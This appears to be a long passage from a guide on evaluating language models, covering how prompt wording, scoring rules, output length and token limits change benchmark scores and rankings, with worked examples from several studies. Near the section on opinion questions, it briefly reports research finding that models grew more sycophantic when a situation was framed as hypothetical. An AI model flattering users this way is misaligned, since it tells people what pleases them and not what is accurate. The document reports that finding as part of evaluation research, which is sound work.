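Kostić and colleagues changed the questions themselves. They ran 23 models on MMLU, on SQuAD (a reading test whose answers appear in a passage) and on AMEGA (a set of clinical cases with free-text answers). In one version of each test, they replaced many words with synonyms. In another, they kept the words but changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and the grammar changes lowered it by 1.6.

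They conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar. That could be true, but the damage to technical terms is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. It would also help explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, since losing the terms would hurt a model more if it had learned them. The smallest models also started too close to chance to drop much. Llama-3.2-1B started at 26%, about what guessing gives, and lost one point.

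Replacing words with synonyms barely changed the rankings on MMLU. The reported rank correlation implies that only about three of the 253 pairs among the 23 models swapped places. On AMEGA, about 14 pairs did. AMEGA has only 135 questions, compared with almost 16,000 in this version of MMLU, so more of its swaps could be due to chance.

*DOVE* is much larger, with 250 million answers from a handful of small open models. The most extreme case is an OLMo model whose accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Some of the option orders put the correct answer in a fixed position, such as first. A model that always chose the first option would get nearly everything right with that order and nearly everything wrong with others. If this explains the range, the model has a strong bias towards one position, and the result is little evidence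 of sensitivity to wording. Averages over the other parts of the prompt are more informative. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved Mistral's average accuracy by 8 points. Including solved examples generally made scores steadier, but they still varied considerably.

*Brittlebench* is the most recent of these studies and includes stronger models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst variant in each group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

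| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Padding around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline drop of about 21% is the 21.6 points in the bottom row, where Llama-3.1-8B falls from 43.5% to 21.9%. The other models in the table fall by between 2.6 and 5.1 points when averaged over the four groups. Each figure is the worst case in its group, so a typical variant lowers the score less. The first group has six variants and the others have three each, which gives it more chances to contain a bad one.

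A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in the study in 63% of cases, counting any swap, however small. Splitting words, for example, left an average rank correlation of 0.967 when the prompt included solved examples. That is roughly one swap between neighbours in every two benchmarks, since one such swap in a list of six gives a correlation of 0.943. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking much more, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.67 without solved examples. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some swaps between closely matched models are probably due to chance. This also affects their estimate that prompt changes cause about half of the variance in correctness for most of the open models, which they describe as an upper bound.

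### Changed answers and misread answers

Hua and colleagues think that most of the sensitivity to prompt wording that researchers have measured comes from the scoring rules. Developers train chat models on instructions in a huge variety of wordings, so it would be surprising if a slightly different template made a model unable to answer chemistry questions it could otherwise answer. They find it much more plausible that the model phrases its answer differently and the scorer fails to recognise it.

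To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and compared conventional scoring with a judge model that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply. The clearest result is for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. With conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

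Rankings became steadier too. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash made almost no difference. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional scorer recognises equivalent formulas and was already as stable as the judge. This strongly supports their view, because it shows that a good scoring rule removes the sensitivity as well as a judge does. The improvement therefore can't be only the result of a judge model scoring too leniently.

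The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret, however, because switching from the conventional method to the judge changed both the model's task and the scoring. The conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which uses no written reply, whereas the judge scored written answers. The drop from 0.28 to 0.005 therefore shows that the method matters greatly, but not that the first scorer misread correct replies, since there were none to read. NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, is a cleaner comparison because both methods scored written answers. The average rank correlation there rose from 0.59 to 0.87.

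Some real sensitivity to the template also remained. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the answers to 86% of the questions were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA-Diamond, this was true of only 52%, so whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template for almost half of these hard questions. The benchmark average can stay the same despite these changes, because questions that go from right to wrong offset those that go from wrong to right. For the four open models, the rank correlation on GPQA-Diamond was only 0.50 even with the judge.

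Rigid scoring explains much of the largest swings in scores, but models also change some of their answers when the template changes, especially on questions that are hard for them.

*Brittlebench* probably contains both effects. Its scorer counts a multiple-choice answer only if the model puts it inside a special answer tag. When the prompt included solved examples and quotation marks around the text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, roughly half what random guesses inside the tag would score. The most likely explanation is that many replies had no answer the scorer could read. The study's headline figure, the 21.6-point fall, also comes from quotation marks, so unreadable replies may have inflated it.

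An evaluator can separate the two effects by keeping the replies fixed and changing only the scorer. To do this, the evaluator saves every reply in full, scores it with both the rule and a judge model, and has a sample labeled by a person who isn't told which template produced each reply. The sample should include plenty of questions whose mark changed between templates.

Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 with one template and 62 with another, with 22 questions going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. A person reads the 22 replies newly marked wrong and finds that 17 of them give the correct answer in a form the scoring rule missed. If the rule scored every other reply correctly, the true score with the second template is 79, and scoring errors account for 17 of the 18 points lost. The model still changed nine of its answers, five for the worse and four for the better.

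The evaluator should also run the first template several times. If nine answers change between two runs of the same prompt, nine changes after switching to the new template are no more than chance would produce.

Log-likelihood scoring produces no reply to reread, so the evaluator can have the model write out its answers under each template and see whether they change. If only the probabilities change, the sensitivity comes from the scoring method and may not matter to people who use only the model's written answers.

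Whether a misread answer counts as the model's failure depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can feed its answers into other software, leaving out the required tag is a failure, and a lenient judge would hide it. The evaluator should give credit for a correct answer in any readable form when the claim is about knowledge of chemistry.

### Do reasoning models care less?

Some evidence suggests that models which work through a problem before answering are less sensitive to the prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran six models on seven benchmarks with a standard prompt and four structured ones. Some of the structured prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two came from software that searches for good instructions and examples. With the best prompt for each model, o3 Mini, the only reasoning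 model in the study, gained 2.3 points on average, while the other five gained between 4.8 and 12.6.

Most of the gain for those five came from asking them to reason. Across all six models, putting the standard instruction into the new structure raised the average from 60.5% to 61.4%, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2%. Using software to search for better prompts then added almost nothing. o3 Mini may have gained little because it was already reasoning without being asked. The study is only partly about wording, because asking a model to reason also changes how much it writes before it answers.

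o3 Mini's result on GPQA is an exception to the average. Its score rose from 57.6% to 68.4%, and nine of those 11 points came from the new structure alone, without a request to reason or any solved examples. Aali and colleagues ran each prompt once on 446 questions, so chance could account for some of the gain, but an effect this large from a change of format is a reason not to assume that reasoning models are unaffected by prompt format.

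The GPT-5 results in *Brittlebench* apply only to the model with minimal reasoning, which is how Romanou and colleagues ran it. They point out that many evaluators do the same to save money, and that its scores would probably be higher with more reasoning. They also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step on prompts with typos, missing words or extra spaces. Its accuracy improved, but these changes still lowered it by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without step-by-step reasoning.

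By contrast, Epoch AI found that the choice of prompt made no detectable difference when it tested gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. On balance, wording probably matters less for reasoning models on short questions with clear answers. But the evidence is limited, and none of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. The easiest way to find out for a particular model is to run a dozen prompt variants on it.

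### Questions with no correct answer

People also give language models political questionnaires and value surveys, and treat the answers as the model's opinions. When changing the prompt changes one of these answers, the result is harder to interpret than it is for a factual question. A model that switches from silicon to sodium on the ionisation question has made a mistake, but if it switches from "agree" to "disagree" on a question about taxes, neither answer is wrong, and nothing shows which is the model's view, or whether it has one.

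Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared models from four open families on three tests with correct answers (including MMLU) and three surveys of opinions and values (including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey). For each question and each kind of change, they measured consistency, the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer. If eight of ten variants produce "agree", consistency is 0.8.

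| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| New answer labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Order of the options | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The opinion questions were less stable than the factual ones under every kind of change. The gap was tiny for synonyms and spelling mistakes but large for changes in layout, perhaps because a model relies more on how the options look when a question has no factual answer.

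The dramatic figures for option order need the most caution. The paper explains how the researchers matched new labels to the original options, and it mentions tracking the correct answer when they shuffled the options. It doesn't explain how they matched shuffled survey answers, which have no correct option to track. If the code compared letters, a model that kept choosing "agree" would look inconsistent whenever "agree" moved from A to D. Excluding the option-order tests, average consistency is 0.91 for questions with a correct answer and 0.86 for opinion questions, a smaller gap than the full results suggest.

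This measure also treats all changes alike. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as moving from "agree" to "strongly disagree", although only the second would change how someone describes the model's politics. Evaluators describing a model's views should report how its answers are spread across the prompt variants and how often they switch between agreement and disagreement.

Checking the variants is also harder, because there is no answer key and people have to judge whether two versions ask for the same opinion. Added context is especially risky. Telling a model that it is a chemistry teacher does not change the correct answer to a question about silicon, but telling it that it is a trade unionist gives it a reason to answer a question about taxes differently, so the evaluator would be testing how well it plays a part.

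Alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as lying or flattery, have the same difficulty. In a small exploratory project in 2026, researchers rewrote prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy in 26 ways and ran them on 14 models. The results were mostly inconsistent. A change that made one model look worse often made another look better, and more capable models didn't reliably have more stable scores. On the sycophancy test, though, almost all the models' scores varied more when the wording changed than when the researchers repeated the original prompt. The project used only seven original prompts, two or three per test, so it can't show how common such effects are.

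Presenting the situation as hypothetical did consistently make models more sycophantic, and the weaker models shifted most. But this probably doesn't count as the same task, because a model might reasonably respond differently when nobody is going to act on its advice. An evaluator should decide in advance whether the claim covers hypothetical cases. If it doesn't, the hypothetical prompts belong in a separate test.

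Judge models usually score these tests, so a change in the score may come from the judge rather than the model under test. The remedy is the same as for factual questions, except that people have to label the saved replies against a written definition of the behaviour. If the labellers disagree about which replies are sycophantic, the evaluator needs to revise the definition before drawing conclusions about the effect of the prompt.

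## Varying how much open-ended text is scored

On a multiple-choice question, the scorer needs only the answer letter, however long the reply is. With free text, such as a story or a biography, the evaluator also has to choose how much of the text to score (the continuation length), separately from the token limit. Two evaluators can use the same model, prompts and scorer and still reach different conclusions because one scored 10 tokens of each text and the other scored 50.

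### Why length changes the measurement

Many tests check whether a text contains something at least once, such as a slur, a false statement or someone's phone number. Suppose that each token has the same small probability p of starting such an event, whatever came before. For a text of n tokens,

probability of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an event has a 0.2% chance of occurring at each token, it appears in 2% of 10-token texts, 10% of 50-token texts and 63% of 500-token texts, although the model's behavior is the same.

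Text length also changes comparisons between models. If p is 0.1% for a second model, the first model is twice as likely to produce the event in 10 tokens and 1.6 times as likely in 500. At 5,000 tokens, almost every text from either model contains the event, so the models look equally bad.

In tests of verbatim memorisation, by contrast, scores fall as the scored text gets longer, because every token has to be right. The evaluator gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues word for word. If the model has a 0.98 probability of producing each token correctly, given that all the earlier ones were correct, the probability of an exact match is 0.98^50 = 0.36 for 50 tokens and 0.98^100 = 0.13 for 100. An evaluator who tests 50 tokens will therefore find almost three times as much memorisation as one who tests 100. A model with a probability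 of 0.99 per token would match 1.7 times as often as the first model at 50 tokens and 2.8 times as often at 100, so here the relative gap between models widens with length.

Real passages are less regular, since a name or a number can be much harder to recall than the words around it. The figures also assume that the model samples at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it would pick each of these tokens and so reproduce a passage of any length perfectly. A memorisation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports both the length and the temperature.

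Averaging has a different problem, which is that a single passage counts for less as the text gets longer. One insult dominates a ten-word sentence but may hardly affect the average sentiment of a 300-word story. Adding up over the text instead of averaging can even reverse a result. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) compares the entropy of base models, which have only learned to continue text, with that of versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Entropy is higher the less predictable a model's next token is. When Gemma-3-12B wrote stories, fine-tuning lowered the average entropy per token, cutting the effective number of choices from 8.7 to 2.2. But the fine-tuned model also wrote longer stories, and the total entropy of a story rose by 29%.

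Finally, generated text tends to drift away from the prompt. A prompt about a woman strongly influences the next few words, but a page later the story may be about someone else. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, give an example in which the prompt is about "the ladies" and the model soon introduces a man and calls him a fool. The toxicity classifier scored this text 0.88 out of 1, and that score counted towards the toxicity of text about women. Drift can happen within a few words, as it did here, but it is more likely in longer texts.

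### Toxicity in GPT-2

Akyürek and colleagues tested GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is now outdated, but their results clearly show how much continuation length can matter. They gave GPT-2 openings that mention women or men, generated 20 continuations of each, and scored them with the toxicity classifier. They then divided the average score for women by the average for men, so a ratio above 1 means the text about women was more toxic.

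They used two sets of prompts. BOLD consists of the beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia, and the set by Nozza and colleagues consists of short templates such as "The woman is the most".

| New tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Templates | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

On BOLD, GPT-2's text about women and men was about equally toxic at 10 tokens, but at 50 tokens the text about women was 43% more toxic. With the templates, the gap was 27% at 10 tokens and 23% at 50, so a researcher who used only the templates might have concluded that length hardly matters. Sentiment on BOLD differed little between women and men at almost any length.

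The table has no margins of error, and the template ratios go up and down without a trend, so some of the rise on BOLD could also be chance. All ten ratios are above 1, which suggests that the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. But when Akyürek and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.6, the direction reversed for the 10-token BOLD texts, and those about men came out as more toxic.

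The rise may also be partly due to scoring each prompt together with its continuation, which the researchers did because classifiers handle sentence fragments badly. With only 10 new tokens, much of the scored text came from Wikipedia, which probably brought the two averages closer together.

The most extreme result came from prompts about religion, where the toxicity ratio between Sikhism and Hinduism was 18 at 10 tokens and 3.8 at 40. A ratio of 18 most likely means that the average for Hinduism was close to zero, so a tiny change in that average would change the ratio greatly. Evaluators should report both averages as well as the ratio.

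A smaller test of GPT-3, with five continuations per prompt, suggests that length interacts with other settings. On the templates, increasing the length from 10 to 30 tokens raised the ratio from 1.22 to 1.31 at temperature 1, and from 1.46 to 1.88 at temperature 0.6. With a second toxicity classifier, the same increase slightly lowered the ratio at both temperatures. On BOLD, the choice of classifier mattered far more than length. At temperature 1 and 10 tokens, one classifier gave a ratio of 1.83 and the other gave 0.85, and both ratios stayed on the same side of 1 at 30 tokens.

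### Factual errors in longer answers

Current chat models write hundreds of words at a time, and many people worry that they make more mistakes as they go on. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, requesting a length of about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Their software split each answer into single facts, checked them against Wikipedia, and then searched Google for any that Wikipedia didn't support. Its verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers on 89% of a sample of 786 facts.

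The share of facts that were correct fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These declines are modest, but a reader may care more about whether a biography contains any error at all. If a biography has one checkable fact for every ten words and errors are independent, a 100-word biography has a 57% chance of being entirely correct (0.945^10), and a 500-word one has a chance of less than 1% (0.905^50). Most of that difference comes from the number of facts, since even at 94.5% accuracy the longer biography would have only a 6% chance.

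Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline in accuracy:

- **Errors lead to more errors.** They changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography to make it false and let GPT-4o continue. Accuracy in the rest of the text was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.
- **A long text is harder to continue accurately.** They asked for a section on the person's early life, followed by 200 words on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words left the accuracy of the career section almost unchanged, at 92.5% and 92.3%.
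- **The model runs out of things it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split between two topics, and balanced the comparison so that both versions covered the same topics equally. Splitting the text raised accuracy by between 2.3 and 2.9 points.

The third explanation fits best. The second 200 words on someone's early life are less reliable than the first 200, while 200 words on a new topic are about as reliable wherever they appear in the answer. The study tested only GPT-4o, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in today's models. Still, if model A states twice as many facts as model B, it may get a lower accuracy score even when it gives more correct facts, so evaluators should also report the number of correct facts in each answer.

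### Length and diversity

The simplest measure of variety within a text is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" and "was" repeat. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse, not Short* that most common diversity measures share this bias towards short texts. They reran an existing method that trains models to write more varied stories by showing them pairs of stories and rewarding the more diverse one. The stories it picked as more diverse were on average 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected, so the method was partly teaching models to write shorter stories.

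Some measures have the opposite bias. DSI, which averages the distance in meaning between the words of a text, tends to score longer stories higher. If one model writes more than another, an evaluator could therefore make either look more creative by choosing which measure to use.

The story test compares whole stories with each other, so repeated words matter less, but length can still affect the result. An embedding model represents each story as a vector of fixed size. Cheng and colleagues warn that this can obscure the differences between long texts, and some embedding models also cut off text beyond a certain length. In their data, which covered stories, code, maths and sentence completion, longer texts were generally less diverse in meaning, although the relationship wasn't linear.

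In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 replies to each prompt. On average, the base model's replies varied most and the fully trained models' replies varied least. They report that output length does not explain this order.

Both findings can be true, because length may affect a model's diversity score without explaining why one model scores higher than another. Karouzos and colleagues also removed the models' written reasoning and scored only the final answers, which eliminates a potentially large difference in length. Their result is good evidence that the loss of diversity in Olmo 3 is more than a side effect of length, but it doesn't rule out that length distorts other comparisons.

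Length causes the most trouble when it affects the compared models differently, and the entropy results suggest that this can happen. Longer programs by the base version of Qwen3-8B tended to be more predictable per token than its shorter ones (a correlation of −0.41 between length and entropy), while longer programs by the fine-tuned version tended to be less predictable (0.61). The correlation was higher after fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. If diversity of meaning behaves similarly, a base model could look more varied than its fine-tuned version over the first 50 tokens and less varied over the first 500.

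### Generate once, score several lengths

The evaluator should start with lengths that match the claim. Ten tokens is reasonable for a claim about a phone keyboard that suggests the next few words. A claim about leaked phone numbers needs only enough text for a phone number, whereas one about copied paragraphs needs at least a hundred tokens. People usually read a story to the end, so in the story test the longest setting should cover most complete stories. The shorter settings then show whether the difference between the models already appears in the openings.

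An evaluator can generate each text once, at the longest length, and score nested prefixes of it: the first 50 tokens, the first 100 and so on. This works because a standard language model chooses each token based on the text so far, so a length cap that isn't given to the model can't affect the tokens before it. The first 50 tokens of a 400-token text are therefore as good a sample as a fresh 50-token text. For lengths of 50, 100, 200 and 400, this method requires generating 400 tokens per text instead of 750. It also makes the comparison more precise, because the scores at different lengths come from the same texts instead of separate random draws.

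Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, used this design to study how much extra reasoning helps with maths problems. They interrupted a model partway through its reasoning and made it answer. Then they went back to the same point, let it reason for another 128, 256 or 512 tokens, and made it answer again. The 128-token version was the first half of the 256-token version, and the 512-token version carried on from where the 256-token one stopped. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 200 problems:

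| Extra tokens | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net gain in correctness per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 19.0% | 1.6% | 0.137 |
| 256 | 26.6% | 1.5% | 0.121 |
| 512 | 36.0% | 1.6% | 0.090 |

More reasoning corrected more mistakes and introduced about the same small number of new ones, but each extra token helped less. A second model showed the same pattern. Chu and colleagues could see these trends only because they tested more than one length.

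Reusing the same text also makes the comparison between lengths more precise. The 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers corrected overlap, at 21% to 34% for 256 tokens and 29% to 46% for 512. But comparing the lengths problem by problem gave a much more precise estimate of the change. The gain per 1,000 tokens fell by 0.031 between 256 and 512 tokens, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.040.

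Free text is a little harder to score than maths because there is no final answer to ask for at each stopping point, and the text may break off mid-sentence. Cutting at the last complete sentence avoids the broken sentences but makes the lengths uneven, so it's worth trying both methods on a small sample. When comparing models, the evaluator should also count words or characters instead of tokens, since models split text into tokens differently and 100 tokens from one model may contain more text than 100 from another.

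Some texts end before the longest length scored; a 150-word story, for example, has no 200-word prefix. If the evaluator drops such stories, the 400-word score will describe only the stories that ran long, and a change in the score may only reflect which stories are left. Keeping a finished story and scoring all of it at every longer length is usually better, because that is what a reader would get. Either way, the evaluator should report how many texts reach each length, as Cheng and colleagues do beneath their plots of entropy.

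Even the longest setting can cut texts short, which matters most for measures summed over the whole text. Cheng and colleagues capped every text at 4,000 tokens. They show that the total entropy left out is at most the average number of tokens beyond the cap (zero for texts that ended earlier) multiplied by the maximum possible entropy per token. The loss is small if few texts reach the cap and those that do would have ended soon after.

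The last step is to plot the score against length, with one line for each model and another for the difference between them. If the difference stays about the same, the evaluator can make the claim without naming a length. If it shrinks or grows, the evaluator should state the length at which the claim holds. If the models' lines cross, their ranking reverses, and "model A is more varied" is true only of short texts or only of long ones.

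### When nested prefixes don't work

Nesting fails if the model knows how much it is supposed to write. Zhao and colleagues set the length by instruction, and a 100-word biography isn't the first fifth of a 500-word one. The short version has to cover the person's whole life in 100 words, while the long version may still be describing their childhood at that point. An evaluator who wants to study short biographies therefore has to ask for them rather than cut long ones short. The same applies to agents that can see how much of their budget is left.

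It can also fail because of how the software generates text. Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and picks the one with the best overall score, so a different length can lead to a different opening. Diffusion language models may fill in later words before earlier ones, and the length set for the text can affect its beginning. In these cases the evaluator needs a separate run for each length.

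A quick check is to generate a small batch at the shortest length and compare its average score with that of same-length prefixes of the long texts. The two averages should differ only by chance.

### Capping, matching and adjusting

An evaluator often cares about length only because it might explain a difference between two models. Suppose model A writes 300-word stories, model B writes 600-word stories, and more of B's stories contain something offensive. The evaluator can cap the stories by scoring only the first 300 words of each. They can match the stories by comparing only those of similar length. Or they can adjust for length statistically, using all the stories to estimate how the score depends on length and then comparing the models at the same length.

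Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, used a cap on text length. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. When they asked the open model Llama-3.1-8B to write toxic continuations of BOLD prompts, 89% of its texts were toxic. After one of the more aggressive forms of quantisation, only 25% were. But the average text had also shrunk from 220 tokens to 81, so the quantised model might have been less toxic only because it wrote less.

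To find out, they capped the original model at 50, 100 and 150 tokens. It was still more toxic than quantised models that wrote about as much. The start of a long text differs from a complete short text, and a cap would hide toxicity that appears late. But that would make the original model look less toxic, so it can't explain why it stayed more toxic. Qwen2.5-14B, another model in the study, wrote slightly more after the same kind of quantisation, with no cap, and its share of toxic texts still fell from 57% to 25%, so shorter output can't explain that drop.

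Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that quantisation itself makes the models less toxic by changing how they represent information internally. The cap supports only the first part of this conclusion, because it rules out length as the cause but doesn't identify the actual one. The quantised Llama model also lost almost 16 points on MMLU, so it may simply have become worse at following the prompt. The researchers used a judge model to remove replies that didn't follow the prompt, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

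Deshpande and colleagues used matching to build their training data. They kept a pair of stories only if the lengths were within five words of each other, which reduced the average difference from 50 words to about one. Matching is easy to understand and compares complete texts, but it can discard most of the data. Together with their requirements for quality and diversity, it left little more than 3,000 of 200,000 pairs. The remaining sample can also be unrepresentative. If model A hardly ever writes 600 words, its 600-word stories are probably unusual for it, and a comparison based on them is weak evidence of what its typical work is like.

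The models trained on these matched pairs still began to write longer stories, so the researchers also adjusted for length when they evaluated the results. They collected 800,000 stories, grouped them by word count and divided each group into ten equal parts by diversity score. A new 150-word story gets a rank from 0 to 9 based on where its diversity score falls among those of the collected 150-word stories. This works with any diversity measure, whether it favors shorter or longer texts. The ranks depend on the reference collection, which contains only short stories by two small models, so an evaluator would need a new collection for news articles or poems.

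Cheng and colleagues adjusted with a regression that predicts the diversity of the replies to a prompt from their entropy per token, their length, the task and whether the model was fine-tuned. The regression fits length as a flexible curve and allows for differences between prompts and between families of models. At the same length and an average level of entropy, the fine-tuned models were less diverse than the base models. But the fine-tuned models' diversity rose about three times as steeply with entropy as the base models' did, so the size of the gap depends on how predictable the text is.

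A regression uses all the data, but it produces an adjusted figure even when the data can't support one. If one model's texts are all under 200 words and the other's are all over 400, no texts can be compared at equal length, and the result depends entirely on the shape of the assumed curve. The evaluator should check that the lengths overlap before trusting the figure.

All three methods also remove the effect of length, which may be part of what the evaluation should measure. Fine-tuning changes how much a model writes, and if longer stories are more often offensive, users see more offensive stories. Comparing texts at equal length helps explain why the models differ. For a claim about what users will encounter, the main result should come from complete texts at their natural length, with the capped, matched or adjusted figure next to it.

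## Setting the token limit for reasoning models and agents

When a token limit cuts a story short, the evaluator can still score what was written. But a reasoning model cut off before it answers has given no answer, so its score reflects both how often it is right and how often it finishes within the limit.

### How a limit turns into a wrong answer

For the ionisation question, the evaluator might have kept a 256-token limit from a test of older models that answered with a single letter.

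1. The model starts to reason. It recalls that ionisation energy generally rises along a row of the periodic table, notices that aluminium breaks the trend, and begins to compare magnesium with silicon.
2. After 256 tokens, the software stops it in the middle of the comparison.
3. The extraction code looks for "Answer:" and a letter, and finds neither.
4. The scorer records a wrong answer, just as it would if the model had chosen sodium.

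Verma measured the effect by changing only the limit. Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, answered the 1,319 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, which were also used in the test of extraction rules. The truncation rate is the share of replies that the limit cuts off.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
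| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of 256 tokens, only 41% of replies finished but accuracy was 52%, so at least 11 percentage points must have come from replies that were cut off after the correct number had appeared. With thinking mode on, the same limit cut off every reply before the answer began. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the extraction code picked up numbers in the reasoning that happened to match the correct answer.

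*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a model that looked broken when tested with thinking on, a 512-token limit and a loose extraction rule. The same model scored 90.5% with thinking off, a 2,048-token limit and a strict extraction rule. Because all three settings changed at once, the comparison can't show how much of the failure was due to the token limit.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) treats finished and cut-off replies as two groups with different accuracy. If r is the truncation rate,

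score = (1 − r) × accuracy of finished replies + r × accuracy of cut-off replies

On GSM8K with a 512-token limit, 99.0% of finished replies were correct. The researchers tried to recover answers from the cut-off replies, and 31.8% of those replies were correct. At these rates, a limit that cut off 40% of replies would give a score of 0.6 × 0.990 + 0.4 × 0.318 = 72%.

The 99.0% figure leaves out the cut-off replies and so overstates the model's real accuracy. Models tend to finish easy questions sooner, so the finished replies cover an easier set of questions than the full benchmark. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would understate the model's accuracy.

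*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) keeps them as a separate outcome, much as a medical trial does with patients who are still alive when it ends. The data include ten replies from each model to each of 1,387 competition maths questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% |
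| Qwen3 8B | 85.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |

The token limit cut off 3.3% of Qwen3.6's replies, and these make up almost two thirds of what an ordinary scorer would count as its errors. Without a limit, its true error rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 5.2%, assuming that the finished replies would not have changed. A small truncation rate matters more for a better model, because the model makes fewer real mistakes and unfinished replies are therefore a larger share of its counted errors.

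### The same limit for every model

Giving every model the same limit sounds fair, but models differ in how much they write. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four open models at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens and counted cut-off replies as wrong. Even at 4,096 tokens, the limit cut off 59.7% of Qwen-3 32B's replies on GPQA-Diamond and 0.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's. The leading model changed on all three benchmarks:

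| Token limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama-3.3-70B, 62.4% | Llama-3.3-70B, 21.3% | Llama-3-8B, 7.1% |
| 512 | gpt-oss-20b, 79.2% | Llama-3.3-70B, 49.4% | Llama-3-8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | gpt-oss-20b, 92.3% | Llama-3.3-70B, 63.3% | Llama-3.3-70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% | gpt-oss-20b, 70.8% | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0% |

The reversal on GSM8K is the most convincing. Llama-3.3-70B led gpt-oss-20b by 14 points at 256 tokens, but gpt-oss-20b clearly led every other model at 4,096. On the other two benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b's lead at 4,096 tokens could be due to chance. The smallest model's lead on GPQA-Diamond means little, because guessing would score 25% and, at the token limits where it led, the test mostly measured which model got as far as giving an answer letter.

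To remove the effect of truncation, Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on only the questions that all four had finished. Qwen-3 32B came first on MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, with 86.7%. But this comparison has the same weakness as dropping unfinished replies. On GPQA-Diamond, it kept only 71 of the 198 questions, probably the easier ones. Measuring how Qwen-3 32B does on the rest requires letting it finish.

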